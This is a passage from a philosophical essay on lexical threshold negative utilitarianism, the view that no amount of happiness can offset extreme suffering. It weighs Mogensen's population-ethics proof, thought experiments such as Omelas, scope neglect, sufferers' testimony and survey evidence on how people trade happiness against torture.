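The pair model can make the threshold look very abrupt. Suffering just below it might lower H by ten, while slightly worse suffering adds one to S, which no amount of happiness can offset. Defenders can replace this jump with a curve. They measure suffering by something that rises with it, such as activity in the nerves that signal pain, and ask how much happiness would offset each level. As in the reply to the objection about high thresholds, the happiness needed grows without limit as suffering approaches the threshold, where no amount is enough.

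For example, if the threshold is at level 5 and offsetting suffering at level x takes x / (5 − x) excellent lives, then level 4 takes 4 lives, level 4.9 takes 49, level 4.99 takes 499, and level 4.999999 takes about five million. This formula is only an illustration, since the proposal doesn't specify exactly how the number of lives rises. It might stay low until just before the threshold, or it might start climbing much earlier.

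Defenders of the curve say that the radical part of their view comes before the threshold. Many utilitarians already accept that for any amount of happiness, there could be suffering so bad that outweighing it would take more. Defenders argue that once someone admits that outweighing a form of suffering might take more happy lives than the universe could hold, it is only a small further step to say that no number of happy lives could outweigh it.

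But the number of excellent lives needed to offset suffering can grow without limit as the suffering worsens and still be finite at every level. This would happen if, for example, suffering at level x took x² excellent lives to offset. The utilitarians' admission is compatible with this, so it gives them no reason to accept a threshold.

The best reason for the steeper curve is that it smoothly connects the judgement that happiness can make up for a paper cut with the judgement that it can't make up for torture. This gives someone who doubts the judgement about torture no reason to accept the curve. Even someone who accepts both judgements could connect them with a sudden jump instead. So the curve makes a threshold seem less strange to people who already believe in one, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

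Evidence from pain would be hard to interpret in any case, because how steeply suffering seems to rise depends partly on what we plot it against. Most people can sit in water at 35 degrees Celsius for a long time, but a few degrees above 40 it quickly becomes hard to bear, so suffering seems to rise sharply with temperature. However, the nerves that signal painful heat hardly respond until the water is above 40 degrees, so the rise might look much more gradual if we plotted suffering against their activity.

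### From happiness to lesser suffering

Mayerfeld gives extreme suffering priority over both happiness and milder suffering, and neither priority implies the other on its own. With a few further assumptions, though, the priority over happiness does imply the priority over milder suffering. The two claims are:

- **Claim 1:** no amount of happiness offsets threshold suffering.
- **Claim 2:** no amount of sub-threshold suffering is worse than threshold suffering.

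Let T be one case of threshold suffering, and let M be any amount of sub-threshold suffering, spread over as many people as we like. Assume that happiness can offset all sub-threshold suffering, so there is some amount of happiness, G, that offsets M. Then:

1. M and G together are at least as good as nothing, because G offsets M.
2. If T were at least as good as M, then T and G together would be at least as good as M and G together, by separability, and so at least as good as nothing, by transitivity.
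3. Claim 1 rules that out, so T is not at least as good as M, and by completeness T is worse than M.

Since M could be any amount, Claim 2 follows. We need completeness only to show that T is worse than M. Without it, we can still conclude that M is never worse than T, which is all Claim 2 requires. Mogensen argues in the opposite direction, from how bad torture is compared with milder suffering to the conclusion that happiness can't offset torture. That argument needs an extra premise.

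Claim 2 is much harder to accept than Claim 1. Suppose one future contains seventy years of continuous torture and two trillion happy lives. In a second future, the torture ends an hour earlier, but the two trillion lives are filled with suffering just short of the threshold. If S counts hours of torture, it is 613,620 in the first future and 613,619 in the second, so Claim 2 implies that the second future is better. Someone may be certain that bliss can't make up for torture and still find this absurd.

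The rising curve doesn't help, because a finite amount of happiness can still offset suffering just below the threshold, and the argument requires only that. Denying that happiness can offset the suffering in those two trillion lives would move the threshold lower, and the same argument would apply to the suffering still below it. To keep Claim 1 and avoid Claim 2, one has to reject separability or transitivity. Rejecting separability means accepting that the comparison between two futures could depend on people the choice doesn't affect, such as those who died long ago.

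Giving up completeness allows a milder view. Nebel finds it too extreme to hold that a single horrible life is worse than any number of lives that are nearly worth living. He proposes that a difference in the important part of wellbeing overrides everything else only when it is large enough. We could adapt this to the pair model by letting S override any H only when two futures differ by more than a thousand victims. For smaller differences, a modest gain in H still wouldn't make up for an extra victim, but after a vast gain neither future would be at least as good as the other. The future in the running case would then be neither better nor worse than no future, nor equally good, so its happiness still wouldn't offset the torture. Nebel came to doubt that outcomes can be incomparable in this way, and in *The Sum of Well-Being* he says he believes completeness is true.

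### Lexical priority in practice

Someone can reach many of the same conclusions while still measuring value on the ordinary number line. Suppose the part of the universe we can affect has room for at most 10^50 excellent lives, and that one life of torture is as bad as 10^60 excellent lives are good. Then every possible future with even one victim is worse than no future. In principle, more than 10^60 excellent lives would outweigh the torture, but that many could never exist.

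Vinding describes a view on which enough mild suffering would be worse than a single case of the most extreme suffering, but the universe could never contain that much mild suffering. This could be true if the badness of suffering rises much faster than its intensity, and if the worst suffering is intense enough. The view also assumes that we can affect only a finite amount of suffering. Vinding adds that an infinite universe might not undermine the view if extreme suffering were common enough throughout it. He attributes a similar position to the philosopher Lars Bergström, who wrote that "nothing realistic that could happen" could counterbalance the bad.

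A weaker view, which Vinding calls lexicality in expectation, holds that if the future is likely to contain enough extreme suffering, no physically possible amount of mild suffering would be worse. Someone could accept this and still think that enough mild suffering would be worse than one person's torture, so the view implies nothing about a future with a single victim.

Critics of lexical thresholds often recommend a very large finite weight, because it expresses how terrible torture is without violating continuity. But the weight has to be enormous to make the future in the running case bad. Someone who thinks torture is 10^20 times as bad as an excellent life is good, rather than 10^60 times, would still judge that future good. Anyone who believes in a finite weight has to defend a particular range of numbers, while the threshold view requires arguing that no number is large enough.

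The two positions also differ on risk, even if they rank every possible future the same way. Suppose a policy would certainly create 10^28 excellent lives, with a one in 10^40 chance of also creating one torture victim. With a weight of 10^60, the expected badness of the torture is 10^20, a hundred-millionth of the good, so the policy makes things better. On the pair model, the policy's expected value is (10^−40, 10^28), which is worse than (0, 0).

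## Thought experiments, testimony and surveys

A scale of value can be consistent whether or not it includes a lexical threshold, so anyone who believes in a threshold needs a reason other than consistency. Most defenders start from cases in which one person is in torment and a great many others are happy, and ask whether the happiness makes up for the torment.

### The child in the cellar

In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would agree to build a world where everyone is happy if building it required torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says he would not. In 1891 the philosopher William James imagined millions of people living in permanent happiness on the condition that one distant "lost soul" leads a life of lonely torture. He thought we would feel at once how hideous it would be to accept and enjoy happiness on those terms.

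Ursula K. Le Guin's short story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) describes a joyful city that keeps one starving child in a cellar, naked and covered in sores. If anyone rescued the child, the city's happiness would end that day. Everyone eventually learns this, and most come to accept it, but now and then someone leaves the city and never returns. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2023) writes that anyone troubled by the story should hesitate to say that good lives outweigh bad ones in the actual world, where about 200 million people rate their own lives in the worst category available.

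Mogensen doubts that our reaction to Omelas supports LTNU. He thinks readers sympathise with the people who leave because the city wrongs the child and they no longer want a part in it. Leaving doesn't help the child, so it makes little sense as an attempt to improve the world. The two older examples also fit his explanation. Ivan asks whether Alyosha would consent to be the builder, and James calls it hideous to enjoy the happiness after deliberately accepting the bargain.

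To test this, Mogensen changes the story so that nobody uses the child. She now lives in a far-off country, and the happiness of Omelas doesn't depend on her suffering, but any attempt to rescue her would destroy that happiness as a side effect. In this case, he no longer judges that the city's happiness is too little to justify letting her suffering continue. But Mayerfeld, writing about James's version, reports that his intuition survives even when the one person's suffering is no longer a means to everyone else's happiness.

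Both philosophers are reporting on themselves, and neither report shows that the other is mistaken. In Mogensen's variant, as in the original story, rescuing the child would also ruin the lives of people who already exist, so someone could refuse to rescue the child without believing that the city's happiness offsets the torture.

A cleaner test would involve no decision by anyone. Suppose astronomers find traces of a civilisation that died out a billion years ago. It contained 10^28 excellent lives and one person who spent their whole life in agony from a disease that nobody caused and nobody could cure. Someone who accepts LTNU and places this agony past the threshold has to say that it would have been better if the civilisation had never existed. Some people who would walk away from Omelas might well disagree.

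The numbers in the stories are also too small to establish a threshold. Omelas is a single city, and James mentions millions. Someone could think that a life of torture is a trillion times as bad as an excellent life is good. That person should reject James's bargain on grounds of value alone, but would still count the future in the running case as good.

### Someone who will live every life

Defenders of the threshold can get around Mogensen's explanation by giving the suffering and the happiness to the same person. In their thought experiment, a chooser will live every life in a possible world, one after another. The chooser makes no errors in reasoning, knows exactly how each experience would feel, and cares only about their own pleasure and suffering. If pleasure and suffering are all that matter, as many utilitarians believe, whatever is best for this chooser is also best overall. Someone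 offers the chooser seventy years of the worst possible torture, followed by any amount of bliss. If the bliss filled 10^28 lives of eighty years each, it would last about 6 × 10^19 times the current age of the universe.

Defenders predict that the chooser would refuse. They also think someone who accepted would call it a terrible mistake when looking back during the bliss. If you would refuse the offer but think an ideally rational chooser would accept it, they ask you to explain what you are getting wrong, given that the choice is simple and purely selfish.

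One possible explanation is ignorance, since nobody has experienced seventy years of the worst possible torture, or even one year of the best possible bliss. The chooser knows what both are like, but we have to guess what someone with that knowledge would choose.

Some people say that they would accept the offer, and that an ideal chooser would too. Defenders admit that the thought experiment can't prove these people wrong, and regard this as the real point of disagreement. A refusal would be more informative than an acceptance, though, because the bliss in the thought experiment goes to the person who suffers for it, whereas in the running case it goes to strangers. One could therefore accept the offer and still deny that strangers' happiness offsets anyone's torture. But if even the person who would receive all the bliss would turn the offer down, it is hard to see how giving the bliss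 to other people could offset the torture.

People's answers also depend on how long the torture lasts. Someone who refuses seventy years may be unsure about an hour and willing to accept a microsecond. Refusing the original offer is therefore evidence about lifelong torture, but it doesn't show that nothing could compensate for a single cluster headache.

The order of events also affects people's judgments, although it doesn't change the total. If the torture comes first, it is natural to imagine someone who can no longer enjoy anything, even when the offer includes a complete recovery. If the bliss comes first, the chooser has the torture to dread. People also tend to care more about what happens to them soon than in a billion years. Assigning the chooser one of the lives by lottery would remove the order, but with one tortured life among 10^28, most people would treat the chance of getting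 it as zero.

### Numbers too large to picture

Critics suspect that we refuse such offers because we can't grasp how much happiness they involve. Psychologists call the general tendency scope neglect, or scope insensitivity. In a well-known example, people were willing to pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence from nine experiments on how people judge whole populations. Participants preferred a population of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000, but didn't prefer 10 billion happy people to 1 billion. When the people were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller population at every size, and more strongly as the numbers rose.

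This is a problem for anyone who relies on the feeling that no amount of bliss could make up for extreme suffering. If adding happy people stops affecting our intuitions somewhere around a billion, an offer of 10^28 happy lives will feel much like an offer of a billion, and people will seem to have reached a threshold whether or not there is one. Caviola and colleagues suggest that worries about crowding and scarce resources may explain part of the pattern, although they told participants to ignore both.

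Vinding (2022) replies in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* that there is also a bias in the other direction, because people who feel fine can't grasp how bad extreme suffering is and so neglect its intensity just as they neglect large numbers. Jacobo Timerman, an Argentine journalist who survived torture, called it "a pain without points of reference". A critic who appeals to scope neglect has to explain why it distorts our judgement more than neglect of intensity does. Vinding adds that studies of scope neglect compare larger and smaller amounts of the same harm, so they don't test comparisons between very different harms. Someone who thinks that no amount of ugly art could be as bad as extreme suffering, for example, isn't obviously neglecting scope.

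Vinding compares extreme suffering with mild discomfort, and the reply works less well when the comparison is with happiness. We know what mild discomfort is like and that each instance is bearable, but nobody knows what the best possible bliss is like, so when we compare it with torture we are ignorant about both. However much we underestimate the badness of torture, the error may still be finite.

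The example of ugly art is more useful to a defender of the threshold, because the reason it gives for refusing is that the two bads differ in kind, which doesn't depend on any number. A defender would then have to show that happiness and extreme suffering also differ in kind, in a way that prevents one from offsetting the other. Many people would resist this, because they think both matter for the same reason, which is how they feel to the person experiencing them.

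Vinding also warns that our reactions to imaginary cases may include an unnoticed judgement about real ones. In practice, anyone who created a vast number of apparently mild experiences would probably create some terrible ones by accident. Similarly, a person who hears that 10^28 lives are excellent may not quite believe it, and may reject the future because they suspect it contains many more victims than the one described.

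### What sufferers report

If comfortable people can't imagine extreme suffering, it makes sense to ask those who have been through it. One patient compares a cluster headache to a finger or pencil pushing into the eyeball and never stopping. Another has akathisia, an unbearable restlessness that some psychiatric drugs can cause, and likens it to being constantly doused in petrol and set alight. They can't rest, work, sleep normally or watch a film, and spend every waking hour trying to survive the pain. Other sufferers call akathisia worse than hell, and it has driven some people to suicide.

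These reports are very good evidence of how bad such states feel. They also show that people can prefer no future to the one they expect. But someone with akathisia expects more akathisia, so we can't infer from their despair that they would refuse another month of it in return for a billion years of bliss.

Even if someone did make the offer, a refusal might show only that a person in agony can't think about it, as with Tomasik's Stop button. People in a panic or in drug withdrawal also say they would give anything to make it stop, and many later change their minds. A defender can answer that the calm person has forgotten how bad it was.

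Some evidence suggests that calm judgements are unreliable as well. Vinding describes a small pilot study by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who messaged students at random times and asked whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average they said no 72 percent of the time, and Metzinger suggests that people tell themselves an overoptimistic story about how good their lives are. He concedes that the data are not significant. People might also decline to relive a dull bus ride, so a refusal doesn't imply extreme suffering. Outsiders can also err in the opposite direction, by overestimating how bad a situation is. Psychologists found that blog posts by people dying of cancer or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, were more positive than posts by people imagining themselves in that position.

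People who have been in agony know what it is like, so we should trust them over everyone else about how bad it is, and probably conclude that it is much worse than we thought. But the experience doesn't teach them whether strangers' happiness could make up for it, or how to rank a world that contains both that agony and 10^28 excellent lives.

### An evolutionary explanation

Tomasik notes on Reducing Suffering that, for most of us, no single emotional event would be worth the same number of minutes of torture. He cites an evolutionary explanation by Carl Shulman. An animal that dies of an injury loses all the offspring it might still have had, whereas one that mates once gains very little, so natural selection would make the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Caviola and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why people give suffering more weight.

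On Shulman's argument, the imbalance may be an accident of our evolutionary history. A mind that did not evolve by natural selection might feel pleasures as intense as our worst pains. By default, Shulman expects the most pleasure that any arrangement of matter could produce per unit of energy to equal the most pain. If so, our refusal to accept torture in exchange for bliss may reflect the narrow range of pleasures we know.

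The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* disputes nearly every step of Shulman's argument. It accepts that death probably mattered more to our ancestors than any single success, but objects that Shulman gives no reason to expect pleasure and pain to be equal, and that even equal intensity wouldn't make them morally equal. It suggests that evolution may also have biased us in the other direction, because creatures that cling to existence almost no matter what will be reluctant to conclude that suffering can outweigh the value of existing. It adds that we have no more experience of the worst possible pain than of the greatest possible pleasure.

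Some people also report that the asymmetry remains even when the pleasure is clearly stronger than the pain. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes on suffering-focused ethics, says this of his own experiences. Roger Thisdell, a meditator who describes many states of extraordinary bliss, denies that pleasure is a positive good at all. Such reports are few, and they come from people with an unusual interest in the subject. They also support a stronger conclusion than a defender of the threshold wants. If intense bliss can't make up for a mild pain, then happiness offsets nothing, and LTNU is false because it allows happiness to offset suffering below the threshold.

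Almost no reward that our ancestors could have won was worth certain death or maiming, so we would expect people to refuse severe injury whatever the reward, whether or not a lexical threshold exists. Such a refusal is therefore weak evidence for a threshold unless the person still stands by it after thinking about rewards that no ancestor was ever offered. An evolutionary origin doesn't make an intuition false, however. We probably care about fairness because it helped our ancestors to cooperate, and few people take that as a reason to stop caring about it.

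### Survey evidence

Philosophers' reactions might be unusual, so other people's views are useful evidence. Caviola and colleagues asked 474 Americans a question very close to the running case, recruiting them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. About half of them imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. They then said what share would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all.

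The average answer was 76 percent, or about three happy people for each tortured one. By that standard, a world in which 240 people out of 1,000 live in torment is still better than no world at all. Anyone who believed that a single tortured life makes a world worse than no world at all would have had to answer 100 percent. Given the average and the spread of the answers, at most a third of participants could have done so, and some of those may have wanted more than 1,000 happy people for each tortured one. The other half of the sample considered lives that mixed happiness and torment, and on average wanted people to be happy 75 percent of the time.

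In a second experiment, 356 people saw a scale running from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. The last column of the table shows the ratio at which happiness and suffering would balance if they counted equally, taking "extreme" to mean 100 points and "mild" to mean one.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share that must be happy | Ratio | Ratio with equal weights |
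|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 2.6 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 4.5 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1.6 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 1.8 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Every ratio is finite, but the second row makes it hard to treat these numbers as exchange rates. Participants were content with 82 mildly happy people for every 18 in the worst suffering imaginable. A total utilitarian who took the scale literally would call that world terrible, and would still call it bad if mild happiness were worth 20 points. Participants gave suffering extra weight on average, but in this comparison they gave it far less than the utilitarian would. They most likely adjusted a rough sense of "mostly happy" up or down a little, without multiplying anything.

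In a third experiment, 278 people were told explicitly that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense. On average, they still wanted about 62 percent of the population to be happy, or roughly 1.5 happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51 percent, the answer someone would give if they weighed the two equally.

In *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, Contestabile (2022) concludes from these experiments that most people hold a moderate negative utilitarianism, which gives suffering extra but finite weight. He applies such a weight to global surveys in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. The average is slightly above the midpoint, but doubling the weight of the scores below 5 makes the overall balance negative. A weight of two or three could therefore change one's view of the present world, but not of a future with 10^28 excellent lives for every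 tortured one.

Caviola and colleagues asked 157 participants to imagine a world of a million people with neutral lives. Participants thought that adding one extremely happy person was about as good as adding one extremely unhappy person was bad. The philosopher William MacAskill cites this result as evidence that people's judgements are symmetrical. Vinding objects in *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* that many of the study's other findings are asymmetrical. Vinding is right about that, but none of those findings shows that participants on average refused to let happiness offset suffering.

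There are reasons to be cautious about all these answers. In another experiment, participants compared 1,000 people at −100 with a population that contained the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −90. They tended to prefer the second population, apparently because its average was higher, although it contains nearly twice as much suffering. Total utilitarians and people who believe in a threshold can agree that this is a mistake. Other researchers have since found that the usual attention checks miss some careless answers on Mechanical Turk. David Reinstein, who organised two expert evaluations of the study for a group called the Unjournal, describes it as a strong start that needs following up.

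People become much more demanding when they have to act. In a pilot study, Caviola's team asked what ratio of happy to unhappy people would make participants willing to push a button that creates a new world. The average answer was about 100 to one, which is still a finite weight, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. In an earlier pilot by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman (2001), pressing a button would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten other people a minute of equally intense pleasure. All 14 participants refused to press it. When the researchers asked how many people would have to benefit, all but one said no number would be enough.

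This is the clearest refusal at any ratio in the survey evidence, but it comes from 14 people and concerns a single minute of pain. They were also deciding whether to hurt someone to benefit others, so Mogensen's explanation of Omelas applies to them too. In a version where one other person received all the pleasure, the least pleasure anyone required was 800 minutes.

Refusals are also common when people imagine themselves suffering. In 2015 Tomasik asked about 100 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine a genie who would burn them in petrol for one minute in exchange for extra years of happy, youthful life. Reducing Suffering's *A small Mechanical Turk survey on ethics and animal welfare* reports that almost half would not accept any number of years, although the largest option was a range ending at a trillion trillion trillion years. Tomasik cautions that some respondents may have distrusted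 the genie, assumed that their burns would never heal, or not wanted a longer life.

The blog Slate Star Codex asked its readers how sure of going to Heaven they would need to be to prefer a world with both Heaven and Hell to one where death is the end. *Survey Results* (2016) reports that 320 of the 1,090 respondents required certainty. They seem to refuse any risk of Hell, however great the reward. But another 69 would accept certain damnation, which suggests that respondents imagined very different Hells. Respondents also chose to take part and were told to think only of themselves. Since Hell is usually supposed to last forever, someone could refuse any risk of it and still accept a finite period of torture for enough bliss.

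The clearest refusals to accept any ratio came from people who imagined inflicting or undergoing the pain, although many others who imagined the same thing would have accepted a finite ratio. When people judged a world from outside, their average answers were finite. LTNU is a claim about how good worlds are, so the outside judgements are more relevant, and on average they count against it. A defender can reply that people who imagine themselves as the victim take the suffering more seriously than people who fill in a percentage. A better survey would describe a world with exactly one tortured person, raise the number of happy people from a thousand to 10^28, and ask only whether that world is better than nothing, with "no number would be enough" as a possible answer.

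## An argument from population ethics, premise by premise

Someone with no firm intuition about Omelas may still hold other beliefs that imply a lexical threshold. Mogensen derives lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU) from five principles, none of which directly compares happiness with torture. He circulated the argument as a working paper in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2024. He wants to know what someone who rejects LTNU has to give up. He doesn't claim that we should accept it, and he thinks its greatest drawback is its apparent support for extinction.

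Mogensen describes a population by how many people have each level of lifetime welfare, with zero as the boundary between lives worth living and those not worth living. Let X be any population, Y any population of only good lives, and T one life at some extremely low level. LTNU is the claim that there is a level for T so low that X is always better than X + Y + T.

Three of the five principles are structural and familiar from the discussion of value scales: completeness, transitivity and separability. Separability means that adding the same people to both sides of a comparison, or removing them, doesn't change the result. The other two concern "barely bad" lives, which are only just not worth living. An example is a long life in which boredom and minor aches slightly outweigh the enjoyment.

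- **The torture premise:** some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of barely bad lives.
- **The outweighing premise:** for any population of good lives, however large and however happy, enough bad lives would make it worse to add them all than to add nobody. This holds even if the bad lives are only barely bad.

The torture premise is attractive because its opposite is hard to believe. In 1984 Derek Parfit described the Repugnant Conclusion: for any ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Mulgan (2002), in *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion*, pointed out that total utilitarianism also implies a negative counterpart. For any ten billion people in excruciating agony, some vast population whose lives are almost worth living would be worse. Mulgan finds this at least as repugnant as Parfit's conclusion.

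Mogensen supports the outweighing premise with the thought that no lives are so valuable that we should accept any number of lives not worth living in order to have them. He admits that readers may be less sure of this when the bad lives are only barely bad, but he expects many to still agree.

### The proof in small numbers

T stands for one tortured life, B for one barely bad life and E for one excellent life. If the torture premise is true of four tortured lives, then 4T is worse than any number of B. The first half of the proof shows that a single T must then also be worse than any number of B.

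Suppose it isn't. By completeness, T is then at least as good as some number of barely bad lives, say 100.

1. T is at least as good as 100B.
2. Adding T to both sides, 2T is at least as good as 100B + T.
3. Adding 100B to both sides of step 1 instead, 100B + T is at least as good as 200B.
4. By transitivity, 2T is at least as good as 200B.
5. Repeating the process, 3T is at least as good as 300B, and 4T is at least as good as 400B.

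This contradicts the premise that 4T is worse than any number of B, including 400. One tortured life must therefore be worse than any number of barely bad lives. The same argument works if we start with ten billion tortured lives instead of four, but it takes more repetitions.

The second half of the argument introduces happiness. The outweighing premise implies that some number of barely bad lives would outweigh ten excellent lives. Suppose 50 is enough.

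1. An empty world is better than 10E + 50B.
2. 50B is better than T, by the first half of the proof.
3. Adding ten excellent lives to both sides, 10E + 50B is better than 10E + T.
4. By transitivity, an empty world is better than 10E + T.

Outweighing 10^28 excellent lives might take far more than 50 barely bad lives, but some finite number would be enough, and one tortured life is worse than any finite number of barely bad lives. Separability lets us add the inhabitants of a populated world to both sides of the comparison, so the argument holds for a populated world as well as an empty one, and it yields LTNU.

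The proof is valid. The five principles are also consistent, because the pair model satisfies them all. On that model, a tortured life is (1, 0), a barely bad life might be (0, −1), and an excellent life might be (0, 100). One tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives, and 101 barely bad lives outweigh one excellent life.

Once we have derived LTNU, the earlier argument from Claim 1 to Claim 2 implies that one tortured life is worse than any number of lives that happiness can offset, including lives of misery just short of the threshold. This is a stronger claim than the torture premise, which compares torture only with lives that are nearly worth living. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has a reason to reconsider Mogensen's premises.

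### Swapping good and bad

We can test the premises by swapping good and bad throughout. The torture premise becomes the claim that some number of excellent lives is better than any number of lives barely worth living. People who reject Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion usually believe this. The outweighing premise becomes the claim that enough lives barely worth living can make up for any number of terrible lives. The same steps then imply that one excellent life would make up for any number of tortured ones.

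Hardly anyone would accept that, and it contradicts LTNU. So someone who accepts Mogensen's five principles and the reversed torture premise has to reject the reversed outweighing premise. They must believe that enough barely bad lives can always outweigh excellent ones, but that enough barely good lives can't always outweigh terrible ones.

Many people have both intuitions, but together they already amount to an asymmetry between happiness and suffering. Mogensen's argument is useful because it shows how a fairly mild asymmetry, about lives close to zero, leads to an extreme one about torture. Someone who begins by treating happiness and suffering alike can reject both outweighing premises, so the argument gives them less reason to accept LTNU.

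### Giving up a structural principle

Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. He finds separability slightly less certain, but still extremely compelling. Average utilitarians, who rank populations by average wellbeing, have to reject separability. On their view, adding a person at wellbeing level 5 improves a world whose average is 3 and worsens one whose average is 8. Whether a couple should have a child could then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Parfit thought research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to such a decision, and most philosophers agree.

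Completeness is easier to doubt. Nebel illustrates this with two Beatles albums, *Revolver* and *Rubber Soul*. Suppose neither seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, adding one great song to *Revolver* would make it better than *Rubber Soul*, but even then it doesn't seem better. Perhaps neither album is better and they aren't equally good, and perhaps the same is true of some pairs of populations.

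Giving up completeness has its own problems. Someone might trade the improved *Revolver* for *Rubber Soul*, and then *Rubber Soul* for the original *Revolver*. Neither trade is for something worse, yet the person ends up with a worse album than they started with.

Rejecting completeness also does little to escape the argument, because only the first half of the proof uses it. We can still begin the second half with four tortured lives instead of one, since it follows directly from the torture premise that 50B is better than 4T. An empty world is therefore better than 10E + 4T, and no number of excellent lives would change that. This is the weaker version of LTNU, on which some number of tortured lives cannot be compensated for. If that number were ten billion, as in Mulgan's example, it would still be only one life in 10^18 in a future of 10^28 people.

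In a footnote, Mogensen also derives a result about a single victim that does not need completeness. Suppose 10E + T were at least as good as an empty world. Since an empty world is better than 10E + 50B, 10E + T would be at least as good as 10E + 50B. If we remove the ten excellent lives from both sides, T would be at least as good as 50B. But steps 2 to 5 of the first half, none of which uses completeness, show that this contradicts the torture premise. So ten excellent lives and one tortured life are not at least as good as an empty world, and neither are 10^28 excellent lives and one tortured life. They may not be worse than an empty world, but the happiness still doesn't offset the torture.

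### Accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion

A total utilitarian rejects the torture premise. Suppose an excellent life counts as 1, a barely bad life as minus a thousandth and a tortured life as minus a billion. Ten billion tortured lives then add up to −10^19, the same as 10^22 barely bad lives. A total utilitarian would therefore prefer the ten billion tortured lives to 10^22 + 1 barely bad ones.

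The number 10^22 is only a millionth of 10^28. If one future life in a million were barely bad, a total utilitarian using these figures would have to count those lives as a loss equal to ten billion lives of torture.

Some philosophers accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Mogensen mentions that Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson couldn't see why it was repugnant. His only new argument about it is that the drawbacks of LTNU may be a reason to accept it and to be more lenient with total utilitarianism. The earlier evidence about large numbers also supports accepting it. If people can't grasp how much misery 10^22 slightly bad lives contain, their confidence that it could never be as bad as torture deserves less weight.

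Defenders of total utilitarianism often make the original Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept by setting a high standard for a life worth living. They suggest that the lives of affluent people today may be barely worth living, so a vast population of such lives wouldn't be so bad. Mulgan shows that this makes the reverse conclusion worse. As Nebel puts it, a life that is nearly worth living might then be only slightly worse than the life of a typical affluent Westerner. On the total view, enough such people would make a worse world than billions of people who endure torture all their lives.

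One could try to avoid both claims by holding that some number of tortured lives is neither better nor worse than a large enough number of barely bad ones, but this requires giving up completeness. To see why, suppose completeness holds. If ten billion tortured lives are not worse than every number of barely bad lives, they are at least as good as some number of them, say 100. If they are also not better than any number of barely bad lives, then 101 barely bad lives are at least as good as the ten billion tortured lives. By transitivity, 101 barely bad lives would be at least as good as 100, which is false because an extra bad life makes things worse.

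Even without completeness, this middle position doesn't let excellent lives offset the torture. The outweighing premise still implies that some huge number of barely bad lives would outweigh any population of excellent lives. Since the ten billion tortured lives are not at least as good as that many barely bad ones, a population containing both the tortured and the excellent lives is not at least as good as having nobody.

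### Lives that barely bad ones can't outweigh

The remaining way to avoid the conclusion is to reject the outweighing premise. On this view, some lives are so good that adding enough of them makes the world better no matter how many barely bad lives come with them.

Lexical total utilitarianism ranks populations on Nebel's scale, where the total of important goods, such as autonomy, friendship or meaning, takes priority over the total of trivial ones. If an excellent life is (1, 0) and a barely bad one is (0, −1), with important goods listed first, then one excellent life and a trillion barely bad ones add up to (1, −10^12), which is better than (0, 0). The torture premise still holds because a tortured life scores negatively on important goods, but enough excellent lives can offset it.

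| View | Is one tortured life worse than any number of barely bad ones? | Can enough barely bad lives outweigh any good lives? | Is the future in the running case better than none? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lexical total utilitarianism | Yes | No | Yes |
| LTNU, on the pair model | Yes | Yes | No |

This view avoids both Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion and Mulgan's. But it implies that creating one excellent life would justify also creating a trillion people whose lives are not worth living. Nebel requires that an important difference be large enough, and he softens the ranking by adding a second threshold for trivial losses.

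For example, suppose that a gain of more than 10 on the important scale outweighs any trivial loss, while a gain of 10 or less outweighs only trivial losses less than 100 times its size. One excellent life, a gain of 1, then makes up for up to 99 barely bad ones. With 100 or more, the combination is neither better nor worse than nothing. Eleven excellent lives make up for any number of barely bad ones. This version gives up completeness and still rejects the outweighing premise.

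The approach depends on what makes a life go well. If the important goods can come in tiny amounts, a vast number of people with a trace of friendship or meaning might add up to more than fewer people with excellent lives, and something close to the Repugnant Conclusion returns. Nebel replies that some of these goods may not come in tiny amounts. A person might either be sufficiently autonomous or not, or a life might need several important goods together before it counts as good in the important way. Someone who believes that only pleasure and pain matter, and that no pleasure or pain has lexical priority over another, can't use this reply.

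Rejecting the outweighing premise doesn't refute LTNU either. Someone could rank worlds first by how many tortured lives they contain, then by how many excellent ones, and only then by everything else. On this ranking, one excellent life would outweigh any number of barely bad lives, but no number of excellent lives would offset one tortured life. Southan, summarizing Mogensen's paper, rightly concludes only that, without the outweighing premise, offsetting tortured lives with happy ones may not be entirely out of the question. Whether such offsetting is possible depends on how the most important goods compare with the worst suffering.

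Mogensen thinks philosophers have paid little attention to the outweighing premise and may have no settled view of it. He adds that it could decide whether the present world is good on balance. There are about 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish. A cod may produce a million or more young, and almost none of them survive to reproduce. A life of a few barely conscious days and a painful death may well be bad, though perhaps only slightly.

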